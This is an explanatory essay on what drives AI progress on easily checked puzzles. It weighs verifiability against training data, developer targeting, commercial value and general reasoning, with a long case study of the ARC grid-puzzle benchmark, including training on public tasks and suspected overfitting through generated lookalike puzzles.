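# Easily checked puzzles and games as a test of what drives AI progress

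## Which explanations compete, and why do puzzles and games help to separate them?

Researchers have used puzzles and games to test artificial intelligence since the field began, partly because a program can check the answers. This is true of grid puzzles, Sudoku and its variants, many chess problems, and logic problems that a computer can generate by the thousand. Large language models, the general-purpose text systems behind products such as ChatGPT, did badly at many of these for years, then improved at several within a short time.

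The early failures are hard to reconcile with a popular account of AI progress, which holds that AI first masters whatever is easiest to check. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026), a paper on AI in open-ended research, gives a recent version: AI-assisted discovery has advanced fastest where checking is easy, formal and automated, as in code, mathematics and theorem proving. A finished Sudoku is easier to check than almost anything in those fields. In under a millisecond, a program can check all 27 groups of nine cells (the rows, columns and boxes) and confirm that the printed clues are unchanged. Checking that software works usually takes longer and is less conclusive, yet models that wrote good code could not reliably solve a Sudoku.

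Researchers call this kind of unevenness "jagged". Toner, in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, traces the word to a study that Ethan Mollick co-authored and explains it with tasks that look about equally hard to a person, though some are well within a model's reach and others well outside it. So something besides ease of checking must matter. The candidates are the amount of relevant training material, deliberate work by developers, the money a skill can earn, and the model's general reasoning ability. All of these have been favourable in mathematics and programming at once, so those fields are nearly useless for telling the candidates apart. Puzzles and games are more helpful because they sometimes have one of these factors without the others.

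### Verifier's law

Verifiability here means how easily, quickly and reliably someone can check a proposed answer. A verifier is the program or procedure that does the checking. The best-known statement of why verifiability should matter is *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, a July 2025 blog post by the AI researcher Jason Wei. He points out that many tasks are much easier to check than to do, and his opening example is Sudoku. Other tasks, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, take about as much work to check as to do. Still others are harder to check than to do. Anyone can invent a diet in a sentence, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

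His "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He spells this out in five criteria:

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Speed: checking one solution takes a few seconds at most.
3. Scale: it is possible to check many solutions at the same time.
4. Low noise: the result of the check tracks the real quality of the solution closely.
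5. Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to one problem from worse to better.

His reason is that a neural network learns through a long series of small adjustments, and a task that meets the criteria allows a great many of them, with a lot of information in each.

Sudoku meets the first four criteria about as well as any task could. It does worse on the last because a grid is either right or wrong, and one with 70 of its 81 cells correct may rest on a mistake that ruins the whole approach. Wei handles this common defect by averaging right-or-wrong marks over many problems. This gives a smooth score for a model, but it doesn't show the trainer which of two failed attempts at the same grid came closer.

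As evidence, Wei notes that most of the benchmarks (standard tests) proposed for AI were easy to check and that AI has since solved them. This evidence is weaker than it looks because popular benchmarks are also the tasks on which developers work hardest, and Wei himself observes that a benchmark which fails the first four criteria would struggle to become popular. In *2025 LLM Year in Review*, Andrej Karpathy (2025), a co-founder of OpenAI, writes that benchmarks are verifiable almost by construction and that teams in the laboratories inevitably build training tasks close to them. A solved benchmark therefore supports both explanations equally, ease of checking and developer effort.

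The law can be read in two ways. The narrower reading only covers what happens once someone trains a model on the task, so a puzzle that nobody worked on is not a counterexample. But Wei also predicts that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify, and he expects this within a few years for problems that meet all five criteria. If the law is read as a forecast of which tasks AI will solve and roughly when, a solvable, easily checked puzzle that stays unsolved can count against it, even if nobody trained a model on it.

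### How a verifier trains a model

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses checking to build skill. A model tries problems and receives a reward when a verifier accepts its answer. *Tulu 3* (2024), a paper on openly documented training methods, introduced the name. Earlier methods trained a second neural network to imitate human preferences and used it to score the answers. *Tulu 3* replaced that network with a simple checking function that gives a fixed reward (10 in that work) for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

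*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a Chinese reasoning model, gives the procedure in enough detail to follow. A reasoning model is a language model that has learned to work through a problem at length before it answers. For the first version, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, training went like this:

1. The trainer takes a question whose answer a program can mark.
2. The model writes 16 separate attempts at it, each with its working and a final answer. An attempt could run to 32,768 tokens (fragments of words), and later in training to twice that.
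3. The verifier marks every attempt. In mathematics it compares the final answer with the known one; for code it runs a set of tests. A further reward, with equal weight, goes to attempts that keep the required layout.
4. The trainer compares each attempt with the other 15, by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation.
5. An update to the network makes the above-average attempts more probable and the below-average ones less so. Two brakes limit how far the model can move in one update and how far it can drift from a reference copy of itself.
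6. The cycle starts again with other questions, 32 at a time, for 10,400 steps.

No one ever shows the model a worked solution. On the AIME, an American mathematics competition, its accuracy on a single try rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during this training.

Leaving aside the layout reward, the comparison step teaches the model something only when some of its 16 attempts at a question succeed and others fail. If 4 are right, rewards of 1 and 0 give an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the average, so every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that question, even if the verifier is perfect. A model that solves a given kind of puzzle one time in ten will have at least one success in about 81% of groups of 16 attempts. At one time in a hundred the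 figure is 15%, and at one in a thousand it is under 2%.

Ease of checking can help only once a model has some general ability. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes a case outside puzzles, in which successive GPT models tried to reproduce an experiment. Almost every attempt failed until GPT-5, although the number of requirements met, out of 14, had been rising since GPT-3.5. According to the post, the early models' attempts were so far off that a verifier would have had little basis for ranking them. An all-or-nothing puzzle sets a high threshold for that ability, but trainers can lower it by starting with easy instances.

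The gains may not spread far beyond the practised tasks. *Tulu 3* reported better results in each domain targeted by training, but noted that the average across all tests did not necessarily rise. In a modest run with about 30,000 problems, its smaller model's accuracy on a set of school word problems rose from 84.3% to 87.6%, while its average over all benchmarks rose from 64.4 to 64.8. According to Karpathy's review, laboratories ran such training for far longer in 2025, and it accounted for most of that year's progress, so the limited spread seen in 2024 is a poor guide to later results.

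### A verifier for the trainer and a verifier for the solver

The phrase "easy to check" doesn't specify who does the checking or what they check with. In *Rethinking Verifiability*, a blog post on the foundations of the method, Kim distinguishes between problems that someone can check from the statement alone and problems that someone can check only with privileged information, such as an answer key. Competition mathematics is the second kind. A trainer with the key can mark an answer immediately, but a contestant who has written down "204" has nothing to compare it with, and confirming the number is nearly as hard as deriving it. Wei similarly describes answer keys and test cases as work done in advance that makes later checking easy.

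In Sudoku, the trainer and the solver have the same verifier, because the rules come with the puzzle and determine whether a finished grid is right. In chess, both can check whether a move is legal, but checking whether it is the best move takes a chess engine, which a trainer can consult and a language model in the middle of a game usually cannot. In the ARC puzzles, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to infer the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other. It can test a guessed rule against these examples, but a rule that fits them all may still be wrong for the grid it has to complete.

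This makes the failures at Sudoku stranger than failures at mathematics would be, since a model could in principle catch every wrong final grid on its own. Checking helps less than one might expect, for two reasons. First, a wrong digit may break no rule for another twenty placements, and when a contradiction finally appears, it does not show where the mistake was. Second, the model has to carry out the check correctly itself, in text, unless its harness (the software around a model during a test, which sets what it sees, remembers and can use) lets it run a program. Kim notes that a reasoning model which backtracks in its working is relying on a learned sense of what looks right. That sense differs from the exact verifier used to train the model, and it can be unreliable in a kind of puzzle the model has hardly seen.

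### The rival explanations

*Data coverage* is the amount of material from a domain, or close to it, on which a model has trained. The web has a huge amount of code and school mathematics, but far less on a Sudoku variant that one setter invented last year. According to a secondary account of a talk he gave at Stanford, *AI in 2025*, Wei himself includes abundant data in his rules of thumb for what AI will master soonest, along with whether a task is purely digital and whether people find it easy.

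Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), who organise the ARC Prize, a competition built on the grid puzzles, argue in *ARC Prize 2025* that current methods can reliably automate a task if the training corpus contains enough knowledge of it and the task gives a verifiable feedback signal. Both conditions are necessary, so on this view a puzzle can be trivial to check and still go unsolved because the model knows too little about its domain. They cite the gold-medal performance at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and a perfect result in that year's leading university programming contest. These cases do little to separate the two explanations, because both fields had good verifiers, abundant data and the full attention of every major laboratory. Chollet and colleagues also acknowledge that gathering knowledge and building verifiers costs money, so automation depends on people's willingness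 to invest, which the two conditions leave out.

*Targeting* is the explanation that progress in a domain comes mainly from developers' decision to work on raising performance there. Karpathy moved towards this explanation within half a year. In November 2025, his *Verifiability* called verifiability the most predictive feature of a task. He argued that a model had to be able to practise, so a task had to allow fresh attempts, allow many of them efficiently, and have an automatic reward. He expected rapid progress on anything resembling a puzzle with a correct answer, among other tasks. In April 2026, in *From Vibe Coding to Agentic Engineering*, a conversation at an investors' event, Karpathy (2026) attributed the pattern to some combination of "verifiable" and "labs care". He said that many checkable tasks had probably stayed out of the training mix because the skill was not useful enough,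 and he gave chess as an example of a capability that jumped because someone had added data.

*Commercial value* is one reason for a laboratory to care, and Karpathy (2026), a post about the same conversation, presents it as the main one, with revenue and market size dictating what goes into reinforcement learning. He added that he was still not fully satisfied with this account. A formula also circulates under his name, in which a spike in capability roughly equals verifiability times training attention times data coverage times economic value. It appears in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (Karpathy, 2026), which a language model wrote from his talk and earlier posts, and which Karpathy published with a note saying so. Taking the multiplication literally would be a mistake, because it implies that a skill with no commercial value can never spike, a much stronger claim than he made on stage.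 It also counts economic value twice if that value works mainly by attracting training attention.

Developers can value a puzzle even if no customer pays for it. Four leading laboratories reported ARC scores with their new models in 2025, so a good result had some publicity value. Logic puzzles can also be useful for training models to reason in general. A domain that earns nothing may therefore still get plenty of attention, and low revenue is poor evidence that developers ignored it.

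The remaining explanation is *general reasoning ability*, which holds that models get better at problems of every kind, including puzzles that developers did not target. Some transfer between domains does occur. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that training models on logic puzzles often improved their mathematics as well, but had inconsistent effects on coding. For a neglected puzzle to benefit, however, skills would have to transfer in the opposite direction, from heavily trained fields to the puzzle, which the paper's result does not guarantee.

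### The logic of the test

The test uses puzzles and games that are easy to check, so verifiability is high throughout. Data, developer effort, money and model strength differ between domains or change over time, and the aim is to see which of them the scores follow. The most informative case is a domain that developers ignored and then took up. The table shows what each explanation predicts in that case.

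| Explanation | Before developers take an interest | After they take an interest | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiability, as a forecast of what AI masters first | Early success, at about the time of success in code | Little change, since checking was cheap all along | Years of failure in spite of a cheap verifier |
| Verifiability, as an aid to training | Possibly poor results | Rapid improvement, faster than in a hard-to-check domain that gets equal effort | Heavy training with a good verifier and little gain |
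| Data coverage | Good or poor results, according to how much material exists | Improvement in step with the supply of relevant data | Failure amid plentiful data, or success with almost none |
| Targeting | Poor results, even from models that are strong elsewhere | A sharp rise in that domain and little movement in its neighbours | Large gains where nobody trained |
| Commercial value | Poor results for as long as the domain earns nothing | No such phase, unless there is a prospect of revenue | Serious effort on puzzles that will never pay |
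| General reasoning ability | Steady improvement as models improve elsewhere | Little extra benefit from special training | Stagnation while mathematics and code race ahead, or gains that vanish when someone alters the rules |

Karpathy holds that models can be trained on verifiable tasks even when the large laboratories ignore them, because outsiders can build the training tasks and tune a model themselves. This suggests a further test. If a small team can use a verifier to quickly train a modest model to solve a puzzle that defeats the best general models, the puzzle's intrinsic difficulty can hardly have been the obstacle, and lack of practice is the more likely cause.

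Several problems complicate the comparison in the table. Puzzles are all about equally easy to check, so finding out whether verifiability aids training requires comparing them with tasks that are hard to check. Ease of checking still varies somewhat, since it is easier to check that a chess move is legal than that it is good. The choice of puzzles also biases the evidence, in the opposite direction to the selection effect in Wei's benchmarks. People write papers about puzzles that models fail at, so a puzzle that models learned without special help is less likely to have become a test, and the literature probably overstates how badly models do in neglected domains. Finally, developers who took up a puzzle often introduced a better base model, longer reasoning and a new harness in the same year, so a before-and-after comparison is most useful where at least one of these stayed fixed.

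Data supply is a deeper complication because, for some puzzles, it is not independent of verifiability. A puzzle generator is a program that produces unlimited new problems of one kind, usually with a verifier attached. *SynLogic* (2025) assembled 35 such tasks, including Sudoku, ciphers and the Game of 24 (make 24 from four given numbers), and used each task's checking rules as the reward in training. RLVR needs only problems and a way to score answers, not worked solutions. In a domain with a generator, data therefore stays scarce only if nobody runs the generator, so the data explanation overlaps with the targeting explanation.

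Hand-made puzzles are as easy to check as generated ones but much harder to mass-produce. People made every ARC task by hand, each with its own underlying logic, and a program that imitates those tasks produces variations on ideas its programmer already had. When puzzles are easy to check but hard to invent, data coverage remains a separate explanation with its own predictions.

Generators also help with testing. *H²SD* (2026), which evaluated models on Sudoku, arithmetic grids and arrow mazes, notes that freshly generated problems reduce the risk that a model has seen the same instance before. But a model that has never seen a particular 8×8 grid may still have trained on a hundred thousand others from a similar program.

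### Degrees of targeting

Whether developers "targeted" a puzzle is therefore rarely a yes-or-no matter. Four degrees are worth keeping apart, in rising order of deliberateness.

*Incidental exposure* is training on a domain's material because it was on the web, not because the developer set out to improve the model in that domain. Chess games, Sudoku forums and published benchmark tasks all enter training data this way. This exposure can still affect performance a good deal.

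*Training on public examples* means training a model on problems that the makers of a test released for that purpose. *Tulu 3* openly trained on the 7,473 training problems of a school-mathematics benchmark and then reported scores on that benchmark's test set. The practice is legitimate and common, but the result measures skill at a practised format, even if every test question is new.

*Training on generated lookalikes* goes further, since someone has to write the generator. *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025), a report on a ByteDance reasoning model, describes 22 puzzle types, including mazes and Sudoku, each with a generator and a verifier. The developers produced about 10,000 puzzles and raised the difficulty as the model improved. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), a report on another Chinese model, describes about 53,000 synthetic logic problems. In one stage of DeepSeek's training, logic made up 10,395 of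 some 805,000 supervised examples, or about 1.3%, while mathematics made up roughly half. These reports show that at least some developers were deliberately training on puzzles by the first half of 2025, so we can't assume that developers in general ignored puzzles because puzzles don't make money.

*A purpose-built harness* is software around the model that is adapted to one test, while the model itself stays unchanged. It might have the model write candidate programs, run them on the examples and revise them. One harness for the second set of ARC puzzles raised the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 31% to 54%, at about 38 times the cost per task. Such a score measures the model and harness together, so it is weak evidence of how the model alone would do on a different puzzle.

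Outsiders can often see a harness, and they can read about generated training data when a developer publishes the details. Incidental exposure and quiet training on public examples are much harder to tell apart, because many developers of leading models say little about their training data. For example, when the ARC organisers tested Gemini 3, their prompt gave the grids as numbers and didn't mention ARC or colours. In its working, the model still referred to the digits by the colours that ARC assigns to them. The organisers took this as strong evidence that ARC material was well represented in the model's training, but they could not determine whether it had been included by accident or on purpose.

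## Did the ARC grid puzzles fall to better reasoning or to training on similar puzzles?

The computer scientist François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) in 2019 to measure how well a person or a machine handles unfamiliar kinds of problems. He meant preparation to be useless, and a high score that came from practice on thousands of similar puzzles would not measure that ability. Whether Gemini 3 had trained on ARC material therefore matters more than the same question would for most other tests.

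Each puzzle, or task, consists of demonstration pairs (at least two, typically three) and one or more test inputs. A demonstration pair is an input grid together with the output grid that some unstated rule turns it into. Grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours, which language models usually receive as the digits 0 to 9. An invented task, smaller than most real ones, might look like this:

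```
Demonstration 1          Demonstration 2          Test
2 . 5 5    . . 5 5       7 7 7 .    7 7 7 .       . 8 . .    ? ? ? ?
. . 5 5 -> . . 5 5       . . . . -> . . . .       . . . . -> ? ? ? ?
. . . .    . . . .       . . . 3    . . . .       4 4 4 .    ? ? ? ?
```

The dots are background cells, which a model would receive as zeros. In both demonstrations the smaller of two objects disappears and the larger one stays, so the natural answer is to delete the single 8 and keep the row of 4s. But deleting the object with the lower number fits the demonstrations equally well, and that rule would remove the 4s and leave the 8. Someone looking at coloured squares is unlikely to think of the second rule, because the numbers are only labels for colours, but a model given the grid as digits might use it.

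ARC allows two attempts at each test input, so a solver that finds two plausible rules can submit an answer for each. A program compares each submitted grid with the stored solution and accepts it only if the dimensions and every cell match, so a grid with one wrong cell gets no credit even if it follows the right rule.

Chollet had seen AI reach superhuman play in games such as Go with enormous amounts of practice, and he wanted a test on which this would not work. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that every task has its own logic, so a memorised solution is of little use on the next one, and that a few demonstrations are too small a sample for statistical pattern-matching. A solver should need only what psychologists call core knowledge, which children have by about the age of four and which includes the idea that objects persist and the difference between inside and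 outside.

Chollet wrote 1,000 tasks by hand. According to Melanie Mitchell's *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* (2024), they are split into 400 public training tasks, 400 somewhat harder public evaluation tasks, and two held-out sets of 100. One held-out set is fully private, and competition entries must run on it without internet access. The other is "semi-private" and is used to test commercial models, whose owners could in principle keep the tasks sent to their servers. Developers therefore had 800 public tasks to learn from, about a tenth as many examples as the school-mathematics training set in *Tulu 3*, and no two shared a rule. Two people who tried the private tasks scored 97% and 98%, though a larger group averaged 64% on the public evaluation tasks.

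### Five years of low scores

The first public competition took place in 2020 on Kaggle, a site for data-science contests, and drew 913 teams. The winning program solved about 20% of the private tasks by brute-force search. It tried combinations of basic grid operations from a hand-written library until it found one that turned every demonstration input into its output, then applied that combination to the test input. Brute-force program search remained the dominant approach for three years.

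Language models did worse: GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, GPT-4 was still near 0%, and GPT-4o reached 5% in 2024, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). The 800 public tasks had been on the web since 2019, so GPT-4o's training data probably included many of them, but this incidental exposure helped little.

These years are evidence against any simple version of the verifiability or targeting explanations. ARC answers could be checked easily and exactly from the start. People outside the large AI laboratories also targeted the puzzles, but by early 2024, after several competitions, the best entry had solved only about 35% of the private tasks, according to Mitchell. The large laboratories showed no visible interest during this time, so it is unknown what a serious effort on their scale would have achieved.

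In 2024 a new competition with more than $1 million in prizes drew 1,430 teams, and the best score on the private set rose to 53.5%. The technique behind the rise was test-time training, in which a model goes on learning while it takes the test. Mitchell describes how the leading entries worked, in some combination of three steps:

1. Before the test, the team multiplies the public tasks by altering them, for instance by rotating grids or swapping colours, and fine-tunes a language model on the enlarged set.
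2. For each test task, the software makes altered copies of its few demonstrations and trains the model briefly on those.
3. The model produces many candidate answers, and a vote or some other filter picks the best two.

Mitchell was surprised and a little disappointed that this worked so well. ARC had appealed to her because a solver should need hardly any training on the domain, only a few demonstrations per task, and little computation. The winning methods met none of these conditions, but they show how much training on similar puzzles could help. A language model small enough to run on the competition's servers solved about half of the tasks after training on ARC material, while the much larger GPT-4o solved one in twenty of a comparable set.

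A few weeks later OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model. ARC Prize tested an early version, now usually called o3-preview, on the semi-private set. It scored 75.7% with six attempts at each task and 87.5% with 1,024. Mitchell understands the procedure as a vote in which the most frequent answer wins. ARC Prize's published token counts work out to roughly 55,000 per attempt in both settings, so the extra 12 points came from making more attempts rather than from longer reasoning in each one. By ARC Prize's revised estimate, a task cost $26 with six attempts and $4,560 with 1,024. A person would do it for about $5.

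Chollet called the result a qualitative shift. He thought earlier models could only retrieve and apply procedures learned in training, whereas o3 could combine them into a new procedure for the task. He guessed it did so by searching many possible chains of reasoning, perhaps with a second model to judge them. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI thought o3 could simply be one language model writing at length. OpenAI did not disclose enough to show which explanation was right, but in both, the improvement came from computation during the test, in addition to what the model had learned in training.

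Results from later models support this view. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that in the spring of 2026 the newest base models still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 (the original set's current name) when they answered without extended reasoning. By then the web held several more years of ARC solutions, commentary and code, which should have improved the base models' results if exposure to such material were enough. But laboratories teach models to reason at length in a separate stage of training, and they can include ARC-like puzzles in that stage, so a reasoning model may differ from its base model in ARC practice as well as in reasoning ability.

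### What OpenAI trained o3-preview on

According to the announcement of the o3-preview scores, OpenAI told ARC Prize that the model had trained on 75% of the public training set, or 300 of the 400 tasks. ARC Prize said it had not yet tested a version without this training, so it could not tell how much the training had contributed to the score.

People close to the test gave different accounts of the training. ARC Prize labelled the model "tuned" on its graph, and Chollet said that OpenAI had adapted it to the domain using the public training set, which is meant for that purpose. As far as he could tell, OpenAI had not generated synthetic ARC tasks. An OpenAI employee replied that the model was fully general, that the ARC tasks were a tiny fraction of its training material, and that nobody had done further domain-specific fine-tuning on the final version. These statements can all be true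 if the 300 tasks were part of the general training mix and OpenAI never made a special ARC version of the model. Even a tiny fraction of a very large training run can include a lot of practice, because in reinforcement learning a model can attempt the same 300 tasks many times.

The best-known denial that OpenAI targeted ARC came from its chief executive, Sam Altman, in the livestream that presented the results, but transcriptions of his words differ. In one, he says that OpenAI did no specific work on ARC and that the score reflects its general effort. In another, he says "we target and we think it's an awesome benchmark", then "we didn't go do specific", followed by an inaudible word. The second version half admits the targeting that the first denies, so neither is strong evidence.

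OpenAI said that it had not trained the o3 model it released to the public in April 2025 directly on ARC data, not even on the training set, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that this model scored 41% on the same semi-private tasks at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. Comparing these scores with the earlier ones may not isolate the effect of the 300 practice tasks, though it suggests that they added between 20 and 35 points.

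But the two models differed in too many other ways. The released o3 was smaller and handled images as well as text. OpenAI had tuned it for chat and products, and it had less computation available for each problem. At medium effort it failed to return an answer on seven of the 100 tasks, which ARC Prize counted as wrong. At high effort it returned answers for only 37 tasks, which were too few and too easy to report as a score. Most of these differences probably lowered the result, so the gap between the two models is better read as a rough upper limit on what direct training on the 300 tasks added than as an estimate of it. A clean experiment would train the same model twice, with and without the ARC tasks, and give both versions the same computation at test time.

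The released model's score is more informative than the gap. If OpenAI's account is right, this reasoning model solved 53% of the tasks without deliberate ARC training, while GPT-4o had solved 5%, so most of the rise needed no direct practice on the tasks. Both models had presumably seen ARC material on the web, and ARC Prize considers some indirect exposure of o3 likely. Other reasoning systems that produced a single chain of thought scored around 30% at the time, which also suggests that reasoning was a large part of the cause. This inference depends on OpenAI's description of its own training data, which weakens it.

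The released o3 and the specialised winner of the 2024 competition happened to score almost the same, about 50%, on different held-out sets. The o3 score came mainly from general training in reasoning and the winner's from practice on altered ARC tasks, so one cannot tell from such a score which kind of training produced it.

### Correct answers from the wrong rules

A model can get a grid right for the wrong reason, as in the invented task above, where a rule about numbers fits both demonstrations. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens, using ConceptARC, a simpler set of 480 problems built around 16 ideas such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". They asked o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 for the output grid and for the rule in words. They then sorted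 the rules by hand into those the puzzle's designers intended, those that fitted the demonstrations in an unintended way, and those that did not fit. In over 90% of the cases they examined, the grid followed from the stated rule, so the rules are a fair guide to how the models solved the problems.

With text input and medium effort, o3 got 77% of the grids right on one attempt, slightly more than the 73% for human participants. When o3 could also run Python code, it got 76% right, and about 27% of those correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule. That share was about the same for Gemini, about 19% for Claude and about 7% for humans. The true human share may be higher, because the researchers could not classify roughly a fifth of the human rules.

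In one problem the intended answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the least frequent values, sort them in ascending order and return the second smallest. This fits the demonstrations and happened to give the right output, but it treats the colour codes as quantities, which they are not. Beger and colleagues concede that people might take similar shortcuts if they had to read digits instead of looking at pictures, but nobody has tested that.

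Such shortcuts are not in themselves a sign of training on ARC, because any model can exploit the digits. They do mean that accuracy overstates how well the skill would carry over to a puzzle in another form. But nearly three quarters of o3's correct answers came with the intended rule, which would be hard to explain if the model had only found shortcuts.

*Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (2025) offers another explanation for the early failures. It proposes that models fail at ARC-style tasks largely because they misperceive the grid, and that the test mixes up perception and reasoning. In the same experiment, when Beger and colleagues presented the problems as images, o3's accuracy fell to 29% with Python tools and 6% without them. With the tools, it stated the intended rule for 40% of the problems, so it often understood what to do but could not produce the grid. Text input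 removes part of this difficulty, but a model still has to work out from rows of digits which cells lie above one another. Some of the rise in ARC scores may therefore come from better reading of grids rather than from better reasoning or practice on particular puzzles, though practice would probably improve grid reading too.

### ARC-AGI-2, from 3% to 96%

By the time of the o3-preview test, the original set had little use left as a test, and in March 2025 ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2. It kept the format but used harder tasks that require applying several rules in sequence or working out what a symbol stands for. A typical task takes people about five minutes, compared with 30 seconds in the original set. Chollet and colleagues gave each task to between two and ten members of the public and kept only the tasks that at least two of them solved. The average tester solved about 60%.

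The released o3, which had managed 53% on the old tasks, scored 2.9% on the new ones. Familiarity with the format clearly had not been enough, and neither had the reasoning ability of early 2025. Scores then rose quickly:

| Date | System | Score on ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | o3, medium effort | 2.9% | $2.52 |
| November 2025 | NVARC, winner of the 2025 competition (private set) | 24% | $0.20 |
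| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5, with up to 64,000 tokens of thinking | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro in Poetiq's harness | 54% | $31 |

All the commercial scores are for the semi-private tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 solved thirteen times as many tasks as o3 at a slightly lower cost, so higher spending per task can't explain the gain. Price is only a rough guide to the amount of computation, but the model itself had improved, whether through better reasoning, more training on similar puzzles, or both.

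Poetiq's harness, by contrast, raised Gemini 3 Pro's score by 23 points without any additional training. It is what ARC Prize calls a refinement loop, in which the model keeps revising its candidate solutions until one reproduces every demonstration. The solver can therefore use the demonstrations to partially check its answers during the test. According to Poetiq, the same method brought Claude Opus 4.5 to a similar level at about $60 a task. However, the method was specific to ARC, so it still counts as targeting.

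OpenAI's GPT-5.2 also passed 50%, after Poetiq's result, according to the AI vendor IntuitionLabs. In November 2026, nineteen months after o3 scored 2.9%, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb".

Small teams made almost the same progress. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks in the 2026 competition, whose results came out on 4 December. Yi-Chia Chen's winning entry scored 91.25%, up from 24% for the previous year's winner. The winning programs are open source and can run offline. ARC Prize does not expose the private tasks to commercial models, so leaked test questions are unlikely to explain these scores. By late 2026, a system built for ARC could come close to the best general model, so a score above 90% on this format did not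 require a frontier model's breadth.

### Signs of training on lookalikes

The general models may also have got there through practice on similar puzzles. The first hint that they had at least seen plenty of ARC material came in December 2025, when Gemini 3 used ARC's colour names for digits unprompted. One line of its working reads "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." A model that assigned ten colours to ten digits at random would get both of these right about once in 90 tries. The code also differs from the one programmers would probably default to, the standard numbering for text terminals, in which 3 is yellow and 6 is cyan.

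However, ARC's colour code appears in public notebooks, forum posts and solver programs, so a model could have learned it from ordinary web pages. Knowing that 3 means green also does not help a model find a puzzle's rule. The slip therefore shows that the model had seen ARC material, but not whether it was deliberately trained on the puzzles or whether the exposure affected its score.

Beger and colleagues tried to measure how much GPT-5.2's ARC scores depend on the digits used to encode the puzzles. They took the public evaluation tasks of both ARC sets and replaced each digit with an arbitrary symbol, such as an exclamation mark for 0, leaving the puzzles otherwise identical. Over two runs at medium effort, the model's average score fell from 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2, relative drops of about a sixth and a third. The researchers conclude that training on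 ARC tasks had fitted the model to the numerical encoding.

That reading is plausible, but the result has other possible causes. Training data contains many tables of digits, in code and elsewhere, and very few grids of punctuation marks, so models may handle digits better. The tasks were also public, with solutions on the web, and the new symbols may have interfered with the recall of particular answers. In either case, the drop doesn't measure the total benefit from training, because a model that had learned typical ARC rules could apply them to symbols too. Still, 65% in an unfamiliar notation is far above anything GPT-4o achieved in the familiar one.

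ARC Prize suspects something more systematic than exposure. Its *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes how a developer could prepare a model for tasks that the developer has never seen:

1. Ask a model to invent more tasks in the style of the public ones.
2. Have a model solve them, with its reasoning written out.
3. Check the solutions with a reliable verifier and discard the failures.
4. Train the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers.
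5. Repeat with the improved model, if necessary for millions of tasks.

Training on similar puzzles can raise scores even if no private task leaks. If the private tasks resemble the public ones closely enough, a few million puzzles modelled on the public ones will include close matches for most of the private ones, leaving the model less to work out during the test. This is a more general kind of memorisation than Chollet guarded against in 2019, when he designed the tasks so that no two shared a rule. That protection works much better against a developer with 800 examples than against one who can generate more.

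The tools for such a loop are public. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) lists several generators. RE-ARC (2024) produces fresh examples for all 400 original training tasks, which gives unlimited practice but few new rules. BARC uses language models to write new tasks, some of which seem to contain errors. Mondorf and colleagues built their own generator, which assembles a task from a layout of objects, a way of selecting some of them, and an action to perform on the selection. For example, it can place red markers in and around a hollow yellow rectangle and turn the ones inside green. With a different selector, the same layout gives a task about the objects above some reference point. Because each task is a program, it can compute the correct output for any new input, and a cell-by-cell comparison can mark an answer.

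When Mondorf and colleagues checked their generated tasks by hand, 6.2% had inconsistent rules or demonstrations that allowed more than one answer. An automated loop would need to tolerate or filter out such errors. Their generator also covers fairly simple concepts, simpler than the multi-step tasks of ARC-AGI-2. But it can represent every task in the hand-made ConceptARC and thousands of others, which weakens the earlier assumption that ARC tasks are easy to check and hard to mass-produce.

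There was also public evidence that training on similar puzzles worked. NVARC, the team that won the 2025 competition with 24%, combined large amounts of synthetic data with test-time training in a model of 4 billion parameters. Its system scored eight times as high as the released o3 and was far cheaper. A large laboratory that used the same method with a much stronger model could reasonably have expected a much higher score.

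It is unknown whether any laboratory did so. ARC Prize (2025) wrote that it believed this new kind of overfitting was happening on both ARC sets, but it could not tell whether anyone intended it or how much it was helping the models. Its 2026 paper repeats the belief and gives the colour names as its only direct evidence. The laboratories had a motive, because ARC scores bring publicity, and they could practise on the public training set. This makes the suspicion reasonable, but it doesn't show that the suspicion is true or how many points such practice added.

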